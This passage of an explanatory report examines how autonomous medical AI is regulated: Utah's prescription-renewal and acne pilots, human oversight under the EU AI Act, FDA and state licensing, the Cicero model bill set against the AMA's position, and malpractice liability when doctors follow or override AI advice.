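All four tasks are narrow and have fairly precisely defined correct answers. An expert can grade a retinal photograph, and several radiologists can agree on whether a chest X-ray is normal. The standard for a prescription renewal is weaker because it consists mostly of guidelines and other physicians' opinions. To learn whether AI renewals improve patients' health, Utah would need to compare outcomes such as blood pressure and hospital admissions with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

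Each system can also hand difficult cases to a person. This makes caution easy for the software but creates work for the people who receive the cases. If Doctronic escalates 28% of requests, a service with 100,000 requests a year needs enough physicians to handle 28,000.

Except in the acne pilot, the decisions that software makes alone are mostly to change nothing. It recommends a return visit next year, reports no abnormality, or renews a prescription unchanged. A wrong decision can still do serious harm, since a patient with a missed tumour may go untreated. But these decisions are much more limited than managing a disease over time, which is the highest level of the autonomy gradient.

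### What the law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Most AI that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device counts as high-risk. Under Article 26, whoever uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

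The Act does not require a doctor to approve each output. It requires oversight that suits the system's risk, autonomy and setting, and requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A hospital could therefore comply by having a doctor monitor an X-ray system and intervene when needed. But Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and does not require hospitals to measure how many errors their overseers catch. Utah's draft definition of meaningful review is stricter on this point, because it excludes reviewers who are too rushed or overloaded to judge a case.

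The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. European device law, under which ChestLink was certified, applies in the meantime.

British rules on medical radiation require a trained person to evaluate each X-ray and record the result. Software does not count as a person under these rules, so a British hospital could not leave normal chest X-rays to AI as freely as the Danish study might suggest.

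In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states regulate who may practise medicine. Congress has exempted some decision-support software from the FDA's rules, but only if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that treats patients without a professional cannot use this exemption, though that does not settle whether it is a medical device. Whether a professional reviews the output can therefore determine which rules a product must meet, and a company may want to keep a doctor nominally involved just for that reason.

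Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot and, if so, whether it received that review. She also asked whether federal law lets software prescribe an acne treatment or allows only human physicians to do so. The Utah Office of AI Policy says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority. That is correct, but it means a company could comply with its Utah agreement and still break federal law.

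The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe FDA-approved medicines if state law also authorized it, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. The federal health department is also funding the development of AI agents to manage heart disease, as Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare.

### Should a state license AI as a provider?

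Sandbox agreements expire. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, wants a permanent arrangement and has written a model bill for state legislatures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) compares the bill's September 2026 version with the position of the American Medical Association (AMA).

Under the bill, a company could get a licence to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. It would first get a two-year provisional licence. To get a full one, its AI would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The state could not materially restrict what licensed AI may do unless two-thirds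 of an advisory board appointed by the governor agreed. Other licensing boards could not restrict reliance on licensed AI. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

The performance standard is reasonable. Software as good as a prudent doctor would probably help patients who cannot get an appointment, and physicians on a licensing board have a financial interest in keeping competitors out. But the automatic licence would allow companies to treat patients with software that nobody outside the company had tested. The two-thirds rule would also weaken regulators, who might have to persuade an advisory board before they could restrict a licensed service that had begun to miss drug interactions. Utah, by contrast, can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

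In its October 2026 framework, the AMA accepts that AI may take on clinical functions and holds that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". It uses the word "licensure" to mean authorizing a system for a defined clinical task, not granting a licence to practise medicine. A later AMA article is bluntly titled "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* also separates tools that support healthcare from the practice of medicine.

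The AMA represents physicians, who could lose work to licensed AI, and the bill's damages cap and limits on regulators would benefit AI companies. The AMA's approach still fits the evidence better, because the trials and pilots have tested particular tasks. Success with retinal photographs is no evidence that a company's AI can manage depression, and licensing the company as a provider would make it easier to add untested tasks.

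In December, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American physicians, also called for tighter oversight of AI that delivers medical services such as diagnosis and prescription renewal (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). Its recommendations would affect companies only where individual boards adopted them.

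Utah has not chosen between these models. Its slides list several for the medical board to consider, including AI that works under a physician's supervision, approval based on clinical trials, and something close to a physician's licence. Under the last, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards.

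### When a doctor follows or overrides the AI

A doctor who follows wrong advice from AI can be liable for the harm. Under American malpractice law, liability generally depends on whether she gave the care that a reasonable doctor would have given in the same situation, and following the software's recommendation is not a complete defence. The patient may also sue the hospital, or the developer if the software was defective. A new EU directive on defective products makes claims against developers somewhat easier. It treats software as a product, so a patient can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless, but must still show that a defect caused the harm. The directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

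The same test applies to a doctor who overrides the AI. If the AI was right, the patient's lawyer can point to its recommendation in the record and ask why she ignored it. She has a better defence if she had a good reason and wrote it down.

These rules do not reward doctors for combining their judgement with the AI's as well as possible. Suppose the AI recommends an unusual treatment that is better for this patient. If the patient does badly, the doctor will find it harder to defend following the AI than giving the usual treatment, because she departed from normal practice. Liability can therefore encourage algorithm aversion in the cases where AI could help most.

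The incentive could reverse once most doctors use AI and courts come to see its advice as part of normal care. A doctor would then face legal risk whenever she overrode the AI, but little when she followed it. She might accept advice she doubts, and her review would become a formality even if she had plenty of time. To avoid this, courts would have to judge her reasons at the time, not only whether she or the AI turned out to be right.

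### When no doctor sees the case

In the later phases of Utah's pilots, a physician's name will be on prescriptions that no physician looked at. The Office of AI Policy tells the public that licensed professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". But in the signed Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and who does not deal directly with the patient.

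The named physician could therefore still be sued, but the division has agreed not to discipline her for lending her name. She never saw the case, so punishing her as though she had misjudged it would be unfair. But the state should tell the public about this exception.

The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact and requires Doctronic to bear the cost of claims against the state agencies that arise from the pilot. The office says each company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure itself. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a commentator who says Doctronic has accepted liability, for itself and its physicians, for problems the system causes. The later Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, explicitly forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms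 of service, which the state must see before the service starts.

That clause gives Nolla a reason to prevent errors, because the company cannot pass their cost to patients by having them tick a box. The Cicero bill is weaker on this point. It would free the company's medical director from automatic professional liability for the AI's outputs, which is defensible. But it would also cap damages for losses such as pain and suffering when a company takes part in a sandbox. Those damages can be a large part of the claim for a retired patient or a child, who has no earnings to lose.

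The AMA proposes to divide liability according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for the AI's design, hospitals and other organizations for how they use it, and physicians for judgement they can "meaningfully exercise". In a press release, the AMA says clear accountability helps protect patients and support responsible innovation.

This principle would spare the doctor who has nine seconds for each renewal from becoming a moral crumple zone. The hospital that set her pace would carry more of the blame, and it could no longer protect itself legally just by adding her signature. It would have a financial reason either to give her enough time to find errors or to drop the signature and pay for good audits. Courts would need evidence of what she could realistically have caught, such as the time she had, the information on her screen and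 how many planted errors reviewers in her position usually find.
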